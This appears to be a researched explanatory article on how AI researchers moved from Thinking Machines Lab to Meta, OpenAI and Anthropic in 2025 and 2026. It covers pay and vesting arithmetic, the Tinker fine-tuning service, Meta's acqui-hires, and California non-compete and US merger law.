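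Later coverage has often blurred the difference between the pay Tulloch turned down and the pay he later accepted. In Semafor's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that Tulloch had gained attention as one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry. He may have been one, but he gained that attention for pay he turned down. Gizmodo made him a symbol of the spending in its headline, *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta*, but acknowledged in the article that his pay is unknown.

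### The departure from Meta in September 2026

Tulloch worked at Meta for less than a year, in Alexandr Wang's team, TBD Lab. Albergotti first reported his departure on 9 September 2026, citing one person briefed on the matter. Meta had launched Muse, its new AI assistant, the day before, and the person said Tulloch had delayed leaving until the launch.

The Journal reported the story within hours. According to a summary of its report in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), Tulloch told colleagues on Wednesday that he was leaving but did not say where he was going. He did not answer the newspaper's request for comment, and Meta declined to comment.

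On Thursday two Journal reporters, Erin Woo and Meghan Bobrowsky, wrote that Tulloch was joining Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, citing people familiar with the situation. Neither Meta nor Anthropic had confirmed this when TNW wrote about it that day, and Tulloch's own website still listed him at TBD Lab. On Friday the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) added that he would work on performance and inference, which means making model training more efficient and improving how finished models handle users' requests. InternetUA credits its report to another site, ITechua, and doesn't name a source for the job description. But the work would suit someone who had spent years on the infrastructure for very large training runs.

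Tulloch therefore very probably went to Anthropic, though the description of his job there is less certain. The Journal had also been the first to report his move to Meta eleven months earlier, and Thinking Machines confirmed that departure.

His reasons are again unknown. TNW took the departure as a sign that money alone might not hold a lab together for long. That may be true, but the same article says that Anthropic pays the highest salaries in the industry. His terms at both companies are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether he gained or lost money by moving. He reportedly waited for the launch before leaving, which suggests a fairly orderly exit rather than a sudden quarrel.

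### What he could have kept

Tulloch's departure also shows that an employee may collect little of a multi-year package. His vesting terms are unpublished, and Meta had offered some AI researchers faster vesting than usual, so the table below is only an illustration. It is based on a hypothetical grant of $1 billion in shares, a steady share price and an employee who leaves after eleven months.

| Hypothetical vesting terms | Fraction vested | Value kept |
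|---|---|---|
| Six years, in equal monthly parts | 11/72, about 15% | About $153 million |
| Six years, in equal quarterly parts | 3/24, or 12.5% | $125 million |
| Four years, in equal monthly parts | 11/48, about 23% | About $229 million |
| Any of these, with a one-year minimum | None | Nothing |

Under a one-year minimum, an employee who left after 11 months would receive none of the grant. Staying one more month would have secured a sixth of it on the six-year schedule, or about $167 million. In every case, the employee would keep any salary already paid but might have to return part of a signing bonus.

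If Tulloch was willing to delay his departure for a product launch, he would presumably have delayed it another month for a sum like that. So he probably did not face a one-year minimum on a very large grant, or his next employer agreed to make up the loss. He told his colleagues in September that he was leaving, but the reports do not give his last day at Meta, so he may instead have stayed on the payroll long enough to complete the year.

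## The January 2026 departures to OpenAI

Three months after Tulloch left for Meta, Thinking Machines lost two more co-founders in one day, both to OpenAI. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced on X that the company had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer. According to Dataconomy, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, posted 58 minutes later that OpenAI had hired Zoph, co-founder Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher from the founding team. All three had worked at OpenAI before.

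Murati had also told her staff at an all-hands meeting. Before the meeting ended, Metz and Schoenholz had each posted on the company's Slack that they were quitting, according to a person who spoke to The Information. Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, left the next day. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* counts five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI. O'Connell did not go to OpenAI.

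The New York Times reported that another nine or so of the startup's roughly 100 employees had gone to OpenAI or had offers from it. Together with the first three, they made up at most about an eighth of the company. Most of Murati's employees stayed, at least at first, which makes Heath's comparison in Sources a stretch. He likened the week to November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board brought back Sam Altman.

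### Why Murati dismissed Zoph

The two companies gave different explanations, and reports of what Murati told her staff also vary. A source told Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information that Murati cited "unethical conduct", a phrase that the technology publication Core Memory also printed. In another article from the same outlet, a source said the reasons were poor performance and speaking with competitors. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by The Independent, described an internal statement about problems with Zoph's performance and conduct. Wired reported an allegation that he had shared confidential information with competitors.

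Researchers often talk to rival companies about jobs, though a company could reasonably object if its chief technology officer did so for months. Giving a rival confidential information would be much more serious, and possibly unlawful. The articles that repeat this allegation against Zoph don't say what information he allegedly shared.

Zoph disputes the startup's account. He told the Journal that Thinking Machines fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He also said it never told him the reason was performance or unethical conduct, and called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". This denial covers what the company told him, so it does not contradict the reports of what Murati told her staff.

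Discussing Zoph's performance, the Journal's sources said he had worked in a technical role with fewer responsibilities since July 2025. Zoph replied that managers often return to technical work and that he had contributed to several projects. He had also taken time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family.

In a memo to OpenAI staff, Simo wrote that Murati had dismissed Zoph two days after he told her he might leave. Simo also wrote that OpenAI did not "share these concerns" about unethical conduct and had been arranging the hires for several weeks. Heath saw the memo himself, so its contents are in little doubt. But Simo had just hired Zoph and was hardly neutral. It is also unclear from her wording whether OpenAI had investigated the allegation or simply was not troubled by it.

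Much of this is consistent. Simo said the hiring took weeks, and the Times reported that Zoph had been talking to Altman since October without Murati's knowledge. If Murati found out, she had a reason to dismiss him regardless of how well he was working, and Zoph could truthfully say that he had planned to leave before he was dismissed. They still disagree about whether he did anything worse than look for another job, and none of these reports offers evidence that he did.

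### What the founders disagreed about

The dismissal followed a meeting on Monday 12 January. Schoenholz had asked Murati to join him, Zoph and Metz, according to Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines keep Valley on the edge*, an unsigned copy of what appears to be the opening of the Times's article. The three men had become deeply unhappy with the direction of the startup, which was behind OpenAI and other rivals in releasing products and was having trouble raising money. They had urged Murati to make a deal with another company. Meta had discussed buying the startup, and Murati had developed closer ties with Anthropic's chief executive, but neither led to a deal.

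According to the Journal, Zoph and two others, presumably Metz and Schoenholz, argued at the meeting that Zoph should have more power to make decisions. Murati responded by asking why he had not been doing his job in recent months.

The two accounts are compatible, because people who can't persuade a chief executive to change course may well ask to make some of the decisions themselves. If the terms reported in 2025 still held, Murati could outvote the rest of the board. That control protected her from investors who might want to sell to Zuckerberg, but it also left a co-founder who disagreed with her able only to keep arguing or leave.

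The startup's only product was Tinker, a model-training service released in October 2025, and only a limited group of users had access to it. Heath wrote that the company had not been training its own foundation model (a large general-purpose model), though its launch statement eleven months earlier had said it was building models at the frontier of the field.

A former OpenAI researcher who was in contact with the startup's employees told Kahn and Goldman that people there were frustrated by "the lack of clarity on where the product direction was going". The researcher said these problems had been resolved more recently, which is hard to reconcile with three senior people still being deeply unhappy in January. Perhaps the company had settled on a plan they disliked.

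They probably wanted a deal partly for the money. A sale could have turned the founders' shares into cash, or into shares in a larger company, years before a stock-market listing. Murati's decision to stay independent therefore affected both what her colleagues would work on and when they could profit from their shares.

### The stalled $50 billion round

In late 2025 Bloomberg reported that Thinking Machines was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. That was about four times its $12 billion valuation after the previous round, including the money invested, though The Decoder puts the increase at more than five times. It would still have been a steep rise for a company with one product in limited release. Investors would again have been paying mostly for the team, at about $500 million for each of roughly 100 employees, compared with about $345 million for each person on the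 launch list in the first round.

Heath's sources said the startup had already been having trouble raising money for a couple of months. The departures very likely made this worse. Several existing investors told Palazzolo that the announcement had caught them completely off guard.

The former researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had seen a chance to hurt the startup's fundraising by hiring its prominent staff. This is one person's guess about her motives, and OpenAI also had an obvious reason to want three of its former researchers back. But hiring them could hurt the startup's fundraising whether or not Simo intended it.

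A stalled round also makes it cheaper for a rival to hire the staff. Take the hypothetical researcher with 0.5% of the company, whose stake is worth $60 million at a valuation of $12 billion and $250 million at $50 billion, ignoring dilution. Suppose the researcher thinks the new round will close with probability *p*, and that otherwise the valuation will stay at $12 billion. The stake is then worth, on average,

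$60 million + *p* × $190 million.

At *p* = 80% this is $212 million, and at *p* = 20% it is $98 million. If confidence in the round falls that far, a rival can match the stake with less than half as much money. Each prominent departure then lowers *p* for the people who remain, which makes their shares easier to outbid too. This assumes a failed round would leave the valuation at $12 billion, which is generous, so the real effect could be larger.

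### Whether money explains the departures

Kahn and Goldman saw the January departures as part of a wider problem for young AI labs, which have less cash to pay staff than their larger rivals and can offer only riskier shares that take longer to cash in. This describes the choice between Thinking Machines and Meta well, but OpenAI was also a private company, so the three men could not freely sell their shares in either the startup they left or the company they joined.

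The argument still works in a weaker form. As Kahn and Goldman point out, OpenAI and Anthropic had both talked about listing on the stock market within a year or two, which would let their employees sell shares much sooner than staff at a startup with hardly any products. Private companies can also let employees sell some shares to investors before a listing. Employees care about how soon their shares are likely to become money and how much could go wrong before then. OpenAI had the advantage over Thinking Machines on both counts, even without a listing.

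The former researcher said that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that people "are being offered insane packages to return to OpenAI". This account is secondhand and anonymous, and none of these reports gives the size of an offer. Money may explain the departures of the nine or so other employees better than those of Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, who had also quarreled with Murati over strategy and authority.

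Kahn and Goldman suggest two further causes:

- **Computing power.** The large labs buy so many chips that they are priority customers for Nvidia, and young labs may struggle to get enough for their research. This is plausible, although Nvidia was an investor in Thinking Machines and the article quotes nobody who left for this reason.
- **Products.** Zoph was to report to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz to Zoph, which put all three on the product side of OpenAI and not under its head of research, Mark Chen. Kahn and Goldman thought this might mean that they wanted to do more applied work than they could at the startup.

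Zoph's later career offers only mixed support for the second idea. He took charge of selling OpenAI's AI to businesses, which was closer to products, but he left after five months. TIC's en la Web's *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (2026), relaying a report in The Verge from 19 June, says that OpenAI confirmed his departure and gave no reason. In August Google hired him as a vice president of research. A Google spokesperson said he would bring his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini team, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). That is much closer to his work during his first period at OpenAI, so if he left Thinking Machines to work on products, he soon changed his mind.

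His exit from OpenAI also complicates the argument about money. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares when he left, so the prospect of a payout did not keep him there, though he may have kept some shares. Metz also left that summer, so OpenAI lost two of its three prominent recruits within about eight months, even though it had the cash, chips and products that Kahn and Goldman say young labs lack.

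Both men did end up at large public companies, as the argument predicts. But how quickly they moved on suggests that Thinking Machines would have had trouble keeping them even if it had matched OpenAI's pay. Other labs kept bidding for them, and both were willing to move.

### Metz's move to Meta

Metz started at Meta in the week of 24 August 2026. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) cited one source familiar with the matter, who said Metz had joined Meta Superintelligence Labs and would report to Alexandr Wang. A poster on X with a good record on AI hiring had already noted the move. Metz was the second Thinking Machines co-founder to join Meta, after Tulloch, but Meta hired him from OpenAI, where he had spent about seven months.

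Meta employed both co-founders only briefly. On 9 September, in Metz's third week there, Albergotti reported that Tulloch was leaving.

Meta may have wanted Metz as early as the summer of 2025, when Zuckerberg was approaching the startup's staff. A co-founder who had worked on large AI models at OpenAI would have been an obvious choice. None of these reports says whether he received an offer then. If he did, he turned Meta down while he owned part of a promising startup and accepted a year later, after he had left it.

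Metz is not among the seven founding team members whom Business Insider counted at Meta in April 2026, because he was still working at OpenAI that month. Readers could easily include him by mistake because he was on the founding team and later joined Meta. Fried's headline calls him an "OpenAI veteran", while MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) could give the impression that Meta hired him directly from the startup.

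A count made after August could include him among the founding team members who had moved to Meta by any route, but not among the people who left Thinking Machines directly for Meta, because he left the startup for OpenAI.

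## The engineers Meta hired between February and April 2026

Meta continued to hire directly from Thinking Machines. Between late February and April 2026, the press named five more members of the founding team who had joined Meta, and one researcher who had not been on the founding team. None was a co-founder, and most were little known outside the industry.

### Who they were

Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak were the first of these hires to be reported, in late February. Gibson had worked on the supercomputers that train AI models. These use thousands of chips to train one model, and one faulty chip can stop them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. Each time, engineers have to find the fault and restart the run from the last saved copy without losing much work,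 which few people have done on such a scale.

Joshua Gross joined Meta in March, according to his LinkedIn profile, and Business Insider first reported the move in mid-April. He had been a founding member of the technical staff at the startup, according to Infinity Compliance's *Meta poaches another founding member from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab*, a copy of a news report based on Business Insider's. Ziyauddin (2026) wrote in *Meta Hires Fifth Talent From Mira Murati’s Startup* that Gross now leads engineering teams at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Gross had previously worked at both Meta and OpenAI, so he was returning to Meta, like Tulloch and the two recruits from Anthropic.

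Within days Business Insider raised its count of the startup's founding members at Meta from five to seven, adding Mark Jen and Yinghai Lu. Lu specializes in running trained models efficiently. A model runs again for every request, so a small saving on each reply adds up to a large one for Meta, whose apps have billions of users.

Tianyi Zhang, a researcher, also moved to Meta but is not in the count of seven. In mid-May, Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) reported that Meta had hired seven founding team members "plus a star AI researcher", presumably Zhang.

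Neither company has confirmed these hires in the coverage, and both declined to comment for the May article. The evidence is still fairly good, since Gross lists the job on his profile and Business Insider based its count on LinkedIn profiles and conversations with four sources.

### What Tinker does

Gross attracted the most attention because he had helped build Tinker, which was still the startup's only product when he left. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm, for example, might want a model that drafts contracts in its own style. The firm can download an open-weight model for free, but training it is much harder. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which would fill five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs more memory than that,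 so the firm would have to divide the work among many chips and coordinate them, which engineers call distributed training.

Tinker spares its customers this job, as Contrary Research explains. They keep control of the data and the training method, and Thinking Machines runs the chips:

1. The customer chooses an open-weight model from Tinker's list and writes a short program, which runs on an ordinary computer.
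2. The program sends a batch of examples to Thinking Machines' servers. The servers run the model on them, measure the error in its output and calculate which adjustments would reduce that error.
3. On a second command, the servers make the adjustments. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, often thousands of times.
4. The program can also ask the partly trained model for answers and score them. In reinforcement learning, the customer uses those scores to train the model further.
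5. The customer saves the result and can download it to use elsewhere.

The servers do not adjust the whole model. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a published method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. Suppose that one part of the model is a grid *W* of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million of them. LoRA instead learns two thin grids, *B* (4,096 × 16) and *A* (16 × 4,096), and replaces *W* with

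*W* + *BA*.

The two thin grids together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original. Since the large model doesn't change, many customers can share one copy of it on the same chips, each with a separate add-on. This makes the service cheaper to run but harder to build, because the servers have to schedule many customers' jobs at once, keep their data apart and recover from a failure without losing anyone's work.

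That engineering was most of what the startup had to sell, because other companies had made the models and anyone can use LoRA. An engineer who built the system knows which designs failed and where the working one is likely to break, and companies rarely write all of that down. Gross could apply that experience at Meta, which runs very large training clusters.

His departure probably did limited damage, however. The Next Web says he left "after building Tinker", but Business Insider says only that he helped build and ship it. He left about five months after the launch, when the code was written and other people knew how it worked. The startup kept adding models to Tinker after he left, including its own first model that summer.

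### The one-year cliff

Gibson's and Shpak's moves became public almost exactly a year after Thinking Machines launched. Three people familiar with the matter told Business Insider that the anniversary was a natural moment for staff to consider other offers, because founding employees were reaching their one-year cliff, when their first shares vested.

For the hypothetical researcher with a $60 million stake on the common four-year schedule, a quarter of the shares, worth $15 million, would vest at the first anniversary, and $1.25 million more would vest each month after that. The researcher would also be cheaper for a rival to hire once the cliff had passed. Meta would have to replace $60 million of unvested shares just before the anniversary but $45 million just after it.

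The vesting cliff explains when people left better than why. It gives employees a strong reason to stay until a set date and a much weaker one to stay past it, so people who decided to leave at different times over the previous months may all go within the same few weeks. The departures in spring 2026 don't show that morale suddenly collapsed. Some of these engineers may have been among the dozen or more whom Zuckerberg approached in 2025, though the reports don't say so. If they were, refusing then and accepting after the cliff would have left them with shares in both companies.

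The vesting cliff does not explain every departure. Tulloch and the three who went to OpenAI in January all left before the first anniversary of the startup's launch, though they may have started vesting earlier.

Dan Walter, a compensation consultant, told Business Insider that retention at technology startups was the lowest he had ever seen and that some people in his field now want the vesting cliff to come after five years. That would keep people longer, but a researcher with an offer from Meta is unlikely to accept such terms from a startup. In March, Thinking Machines advertised a job designing a new system for distributing shares, with a base salary of $250,000 to $425,000. The listing, as Business Insider describes it, does not specify a method. One common remedy is to give new shares every year to employees who stay, so that they always have a large unvested amount to lose.

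### What is known about their pay

None of these reports gives the pay of Gibson, Shpak, Gross, Jen, Lu or Zhang. However, a founding member who had left and had compared offers with colleagues told Business Insider that some offers to founding members reached "well into nine figures" in cash and shares over several years. This person said of their own offer, "I got an opportunity that I couldn't turn down."

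The remark doesn't specify which company made the largest offers or who received them. It could refer to people who went to OpenAI, or partly to the offers of summer 2025, so it doesn't establish that each of the five engineers received $100 million or more.

For comparison, the startup's careers page offered software engineers $350,000 to $475,000 a year. Sam Agre, who runs a recruiting firm, said that rank-and-file staff at Thinking Machines were so hard to hire away that he had begun sending them messages whose subject lines advertised "$1.5 million" in cash pay. Founding members could presumably ask for more, but the range from a few million dollars to several hundred million is too wide to be much help in estimating any one member's pay.

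Meta could afford even the high end. If it had promised each of the five engineers $100 million over four years, it would have paid them an average of $125 million a year in total. That is about 0.3% of Meta's free cash flow for 2025 (the cash left after running costs and investment), which The Next Web puts at $43.6 billion.

### How five became seven

Infinity Compliance reports that Gross was the fifth founding member to leave the startup, while Ziyauddin reports that he was the fifth to join Meta. Both accounts appear to be based on the same Business Insider story.

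Only the second can be right, because Tulloch, Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz, Gibson and Shpak had all left before Gross's move became public, making him at least the seventh to leave. The Infinity Compliance page also dates Tulloch's move to Meta to August 2025, when the press was still reporting that he had turned Meta down. Ziyauddin wrongly describes Gross as a co-founder of the startup.

The table compares the founding members whom reports have named as joining Meta with Business Insider's count at the time.

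| Founding member | When the move became public | Total named | Business Insider's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | 1 | |
| Christian Gibson, Noah Shpak | Late February 2026 | 3 | |
| Joshua Gross | Mid-April 2026 | 4 | 5 |
| Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu | Days later | 6 | 7 |

In both of the last two rows, the count is one higher than the number of names, so the unnamed person was probably already counted when Business Insider reported on Gross and did not arrive with Jen and Lu. The May article does not identify this person either, and the name does not seem to be public. The person cannot be Metz, who was at OpenAI until the summer, and is unlikely to be Zhang, whom the May article seems to count separately.

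The Next Web still gave five on 21 April, most likely because its writer had missed the update. The article names only Tulloch and Gross among the five and doesn't explain how it counted them. *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain*, a TechCrunch article from about the same time, gives seven and credits Business Insider. The American Bazaar also took its figures from Business Insider in May. The number seven therefore rests on Business Insider's reporting alone. The count also predates Metz's arrival at Meta and Tulloch's departure.

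### Whether the startup lost most of its team

The Next Web also wrote that Murati's company had "lost the majority of the team it was built around". It counted nine departures from the founding group: five to Meta, three to OpenAI and one, Devendra Chaplot, to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Three weeks later Business Insider counted 13, with two more at Meta and two more at OpenAI. One of the latter two may be Jolene Parish, a security specialist whom OpenAI hired in February.

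Business Insider put the founding team at 42 people, 13 more than were on the launch list, without explaining the figure. It also reported that the staff had more than quadrupled since the launch, to over 150. That implies fewer than about 40 people at the start, so some of the 42 probably joined in the following months. The table shows whether The Next Web's statement holds for each possible meaning of "team".

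| Group | Size | Share gone by The Next Web's count | Share gone by Business Insider's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the launch list | 29 | 9, or 31% | 13, or 45% |
| Business Insider's founding team | 42 | 9, or 21% | 13, or 31% |
| Co-founders | 6 | 3, or 50% | 3, or 50% |

None of these shares is a majority. The 45% is also too high if some of the 13 were not on the launch list, which seems likely. Business Insider's own description, "nearly a third", is much more accurate.

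The statement did become true of the co-founders a few months later. In late July, Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving, saying the role was taking a toll on her health and she wanted a more focused job. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that she was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. Murati and Schulman were the only co-founders left.

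Thinking Machines grew throughout this period, from about 30 people at its launch to about 50 in mid-2025, about 100 in January 2026 and about 130 in mid-April, when seven people made up around 5% of the staff. But the loss was greater than that percentage suggests, because the people who left had been there longest and included the chief technology officer. New employees can replace an engineer's hours fairly quickly, but they need time to learn what that engineer knew about the systems.

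### A wider contest for staff

Several outlets presented these hires as part of a spreading war for AI talent. They seem to have meant that more companies were bidding for more kinds of people, including engineers and data-center managers as well as famous researchers.

Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported on 11 April that Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan were going to Meta. All three had worked on OpenAI's effort to secure data-center capacity worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Hemani had worked on computing strategy and business development rather than model design. Meta had also just taken on the team of Dreamer, a startup for building AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026). Together with Gibson and Lu, these hires suggest that Meta was short of people who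 could build and run computing systems, as well as people with ideas for better models.

The Next Web's evidence is weaker because much of it is old. It says that OpenAI keeps 67% of its researchers and Google DeepMind 78%, citing Fortune but giving no date. The same percentages appear in a hiring report that the venture capital firm SignalFire published in May 2025, along with 80% for Anthropic and 64% for Meta. Fortune very probably took them from that report. If so, they were almost a year old by April 2026 and predate Meta Superintelligence Labs, so they cannot show that the contest had widened since. The Next Web also leaves out Meta's rate, the lowest of the four.

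Business Insider counted 29 of the 42 founding team members, or 69%, still at Thinking Machines in May 2026. That is close to the older figure for OpenAI, though the two rates may cover different lengths of time and a founding team is not a typical group of employees. Still, this loose comparison suggests that the startup's losses were less unusual for an AI lab than the word "raid" implies.

The article's quotations from OpenAI's leaders also date from the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting OpenAI's staff. Sam Altman said then that Meta "had to go quite far down their list", referring to which OpenAI employees had accepted. Hires from another company are irrelevant to that claim, although The Next Web argues that the departures of five founding members from Thinking Machines seem to contradict it.

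The Next Web calls the market "a zero-sum contest", in which every hire by one lab is a loss for another. This describes a single move between two labs, but it is less true of the market as a whole, because labs also hire from universities and other industries, and Thinking Machines kept growing while its rivals hired its staff. The startup also recruited actively, including from Meta. When Business Insider asked Carina Hong, chief executive of the AI company Axiom Math, who tried hardest to hire her researchers away, she named Thinking Machines.

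The competition for staff also involved only a small group of people. Meta planned to begin laying off 8,000 employees on 20 May, including recruiters and sales staff. The Next Web describes the cuts as a way to pay for Meta's AI work.

DeepMind has tried to keep staff from joining rivals by enforcing non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor for six to twelve months while DeepMind pays their full salary. Thinking Machines could not have used such clauses to stop Gross and the others, because it is based in San Francisco and California law voids them for nearly all employees.

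AI companies were still competing for researchers that summer. Axios reported that in July Google lost Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

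## Hiring in place of buying: Meta's dealings with other startups

Thinking Machines was one of several AI startups whose staff Zuckerberg tried to bring to Meta in 2025 and 2026. Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. The founder of Safe Superintelligence refused to sell, and Meta hired its chief executive too. Talks with Perplexity ended without a deal, and in 2026 Meta hired the teams of two smaller startups, Dreamer and Virtue AI. These cases differ mainly in whether Meta paid the startup as well as the people it hired.

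### Three ways to obtain a team

A large company can buy a startup outright, make a deal with it to hire some of its staff (an acqui-hire), or offer jobs to its employees one at a time.

| | Full purchase | Acqui-hire | Plain recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the larger company gets | Staff, technology, contracts and cash | Chosen staff, often with a license to the technology | Only the people who accept |
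| Who has to agree | The startup's owners | The startup and each recruit | Each recruit |
| Who receives money | Shareholders, plus staff who get new pay packages | The startup or its shareholders, plus the recruits | The recruits |
| What is left | A part of the larger company | A separate company without its leaders | The startup, with its technology and cash |
| US merger filing | Required above a certain size | Disputed | Not required |

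As far as anyone has reported, Meta simply recruited staff from Thinking Machines, with no payment or license between the two companies. The investors received nothing when staff moved, and the startup kept Tinker and whatever remained of its $2 billion.

Whether Meta buys a startup or hires its staff also affects who gets the money. The pay offers reported in summer 2025 could have totaled at most $7.5 billion. If Meta had bought the startup for that sum after the funding round, investors with the usual liquidation preference would have taken back their $2 billion rather than accept $1.25 billion for their one-sixth stake. The founders and about 50 employees would have shared the other $5.5 billion. By hiring instead, Meta could offer the whole $7.5 billion to 13 people. The comparison is rough, since a pay package also buys years of future work, but it shows why the most sought-after researchers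 might prefer their own offers. Colleagues Meta did not want would have done better from a sale.

### Scale AI

Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, according to The Next Web. Meta also hired Alexandr Wang and some of his colleagues, and the two companies agreed to expand their existing work on training data. In a memo to staff, Wang said the proceeds would go to Scale's shareholders and to employees with vested shares. These owners still held about half the company.

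The people who stayed at Scale had a harder time. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators who wrote to the US antitrust agencies about such deals, say that within weeks Scale cut 200 full-time employees and ended work with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, and many others left because they now saw Scale as effectively part of a competitor. Five months after the deal, Scale was still losing customers and cutting pay.

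The senators were arguing for tougher enforcement and relied on press reports. Scale's new chief executive, Jason Droege, instead told staff that the layoffs came from expanding the company's generative AI business too quickly. But the loss of customers is easy to connect to Meta, because Scale handled data for rival AI labs, which had good reason not to share their plans with a supplier half-owned by Meta. Thinking Machines avoided this problem because Meta never owned any of it.

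### Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity

Meta's dealings with Safe Superintelligence were closer to its dealings with Thinking Machines. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. After Sutskever turned Zuckerberg down, Meta recruited Gross, the startup's chief executive. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported on 28 June that Gross was among the people joining Wang's new team. Days later, Sutskever announced that he would run the company himself, with Levy as president.

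Gross was known mainly as an investor and entrepreneur, so Meta gained a manager and dealmaker more than a research team. Safe Superintelligence kept its technology, its money and the scientist who largely accounted for its valuation. Its investors were not entitled to any payment from Meta for Gross's move.

Meta did, however, pay some investors in NFDG, the venture capital fund Gross ran with Nat Friedman, who was also joining Meta. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta would take a stake in the fund. The deal for Gross was therefore not purely recruitment, though the money did not go to the startup he left.

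Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also held talks with Meta before the Scale deal. CNBC's sources disagreed about whether both companies had ended the talks or Perplexity had withdrawn. Reports of the talks do not describe Meta trying to hire Perplexity's staff afterward.

### Dreamer and Virtue AI

Dreamer, the AI agent startup whose team joined Meta in March 2026, is a clearer example of an acqui-hire. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that Dreamer would remain a separate legal entity, that Meta had a non-exclusive license to Dreamer's technology and that Dreamer's backers would get back more than they had invested, according to The Star's *Meta hires Dreamer’s founders in latest bet* (2026). Dreamer had raised $56 million. Wang, who announced the hires, was an investor in the company.

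Virtue AI sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems. In June, Meta hired its co-founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of its team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Li and Song were to report to Friedman, and Koyejo to the head of the research lab FAIR. The companies did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear whether Virtue AI or its investors received anything.

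Meta's deal with Virtue AI was probably an acqui-hire, though this is unproven. Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？* compares the deal to the team acquisitions common in Silicon Valley. The Chinese outlet adds that Meta was already a customer, that other companies had also shown interest, and that the team considered its duties to existing customers before accepting. Given that interest, the founders could well have insisted that Meta pay the company, but neither Leiphone nor the other outlet mentions a price, a license or a payout.

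Meta's arrangement with Virtue AI ended quickly. Gold (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that Meta was letting go of the people it had hired from the startup. Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". Virtue AI had previously done work for Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. It is unclear whether the company could resume such work or whether its founders could return to the company.

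### Non-competes and trade secrets

California law gives an employer little power to stop its staff from joining a rival. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that keep people from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow restrictions on employees. Since 2024, section 16600.5 has made such contracts unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them.

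Under an exception in section 16601, people who sell a business, or all their shares in one, can promise the buyer not to compete with it. If Meta had bought Thinking Machines, it could have asked Murati, Tulloch and the other selling shareholders for that promise. Because it hired Tulloch as an employee instead, it could not use such a promise to keep him from joining Anthropic eleven months later.

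Suing the new employer is also difficult. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the same court held that a company suing a rival for luring away employees who are free to quit must show that the rival also did something independently unlawful. Stealing trade secrets would meet that test, but offering very high pay does not.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act both protect information that is valuable because others do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Employees must still protect these secrets after they leave. Joshua Gross, who helped build Tinker, could use his general skill at Meta, but he could not copy Tinker's code or hand over unpublished research results. Knowledge of which designs failed is harder to classify, because it can count as a trade secret but an engineer cannot easily forget it.

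Courts do not normally deal with that problem by stopping people from taking a job. The federal act bars judges from doing so merely because of what a person knows. The former employer needs evidence that the person took or used a secret, or threatens to. None of the coverage of the moves to Meta describes Thinking Machines accusing anyone of this.

### When the government reviews a deal

Two federal laws govern mergers. The Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring any part of another's stock or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before larger deals, then normally wait 30 days. The threshold for notification has been $133.9 million since February 2026, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech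 sector* (2026). It was slightly lower in 2025, and every purchase price reported for Thinking Machines was far above it.

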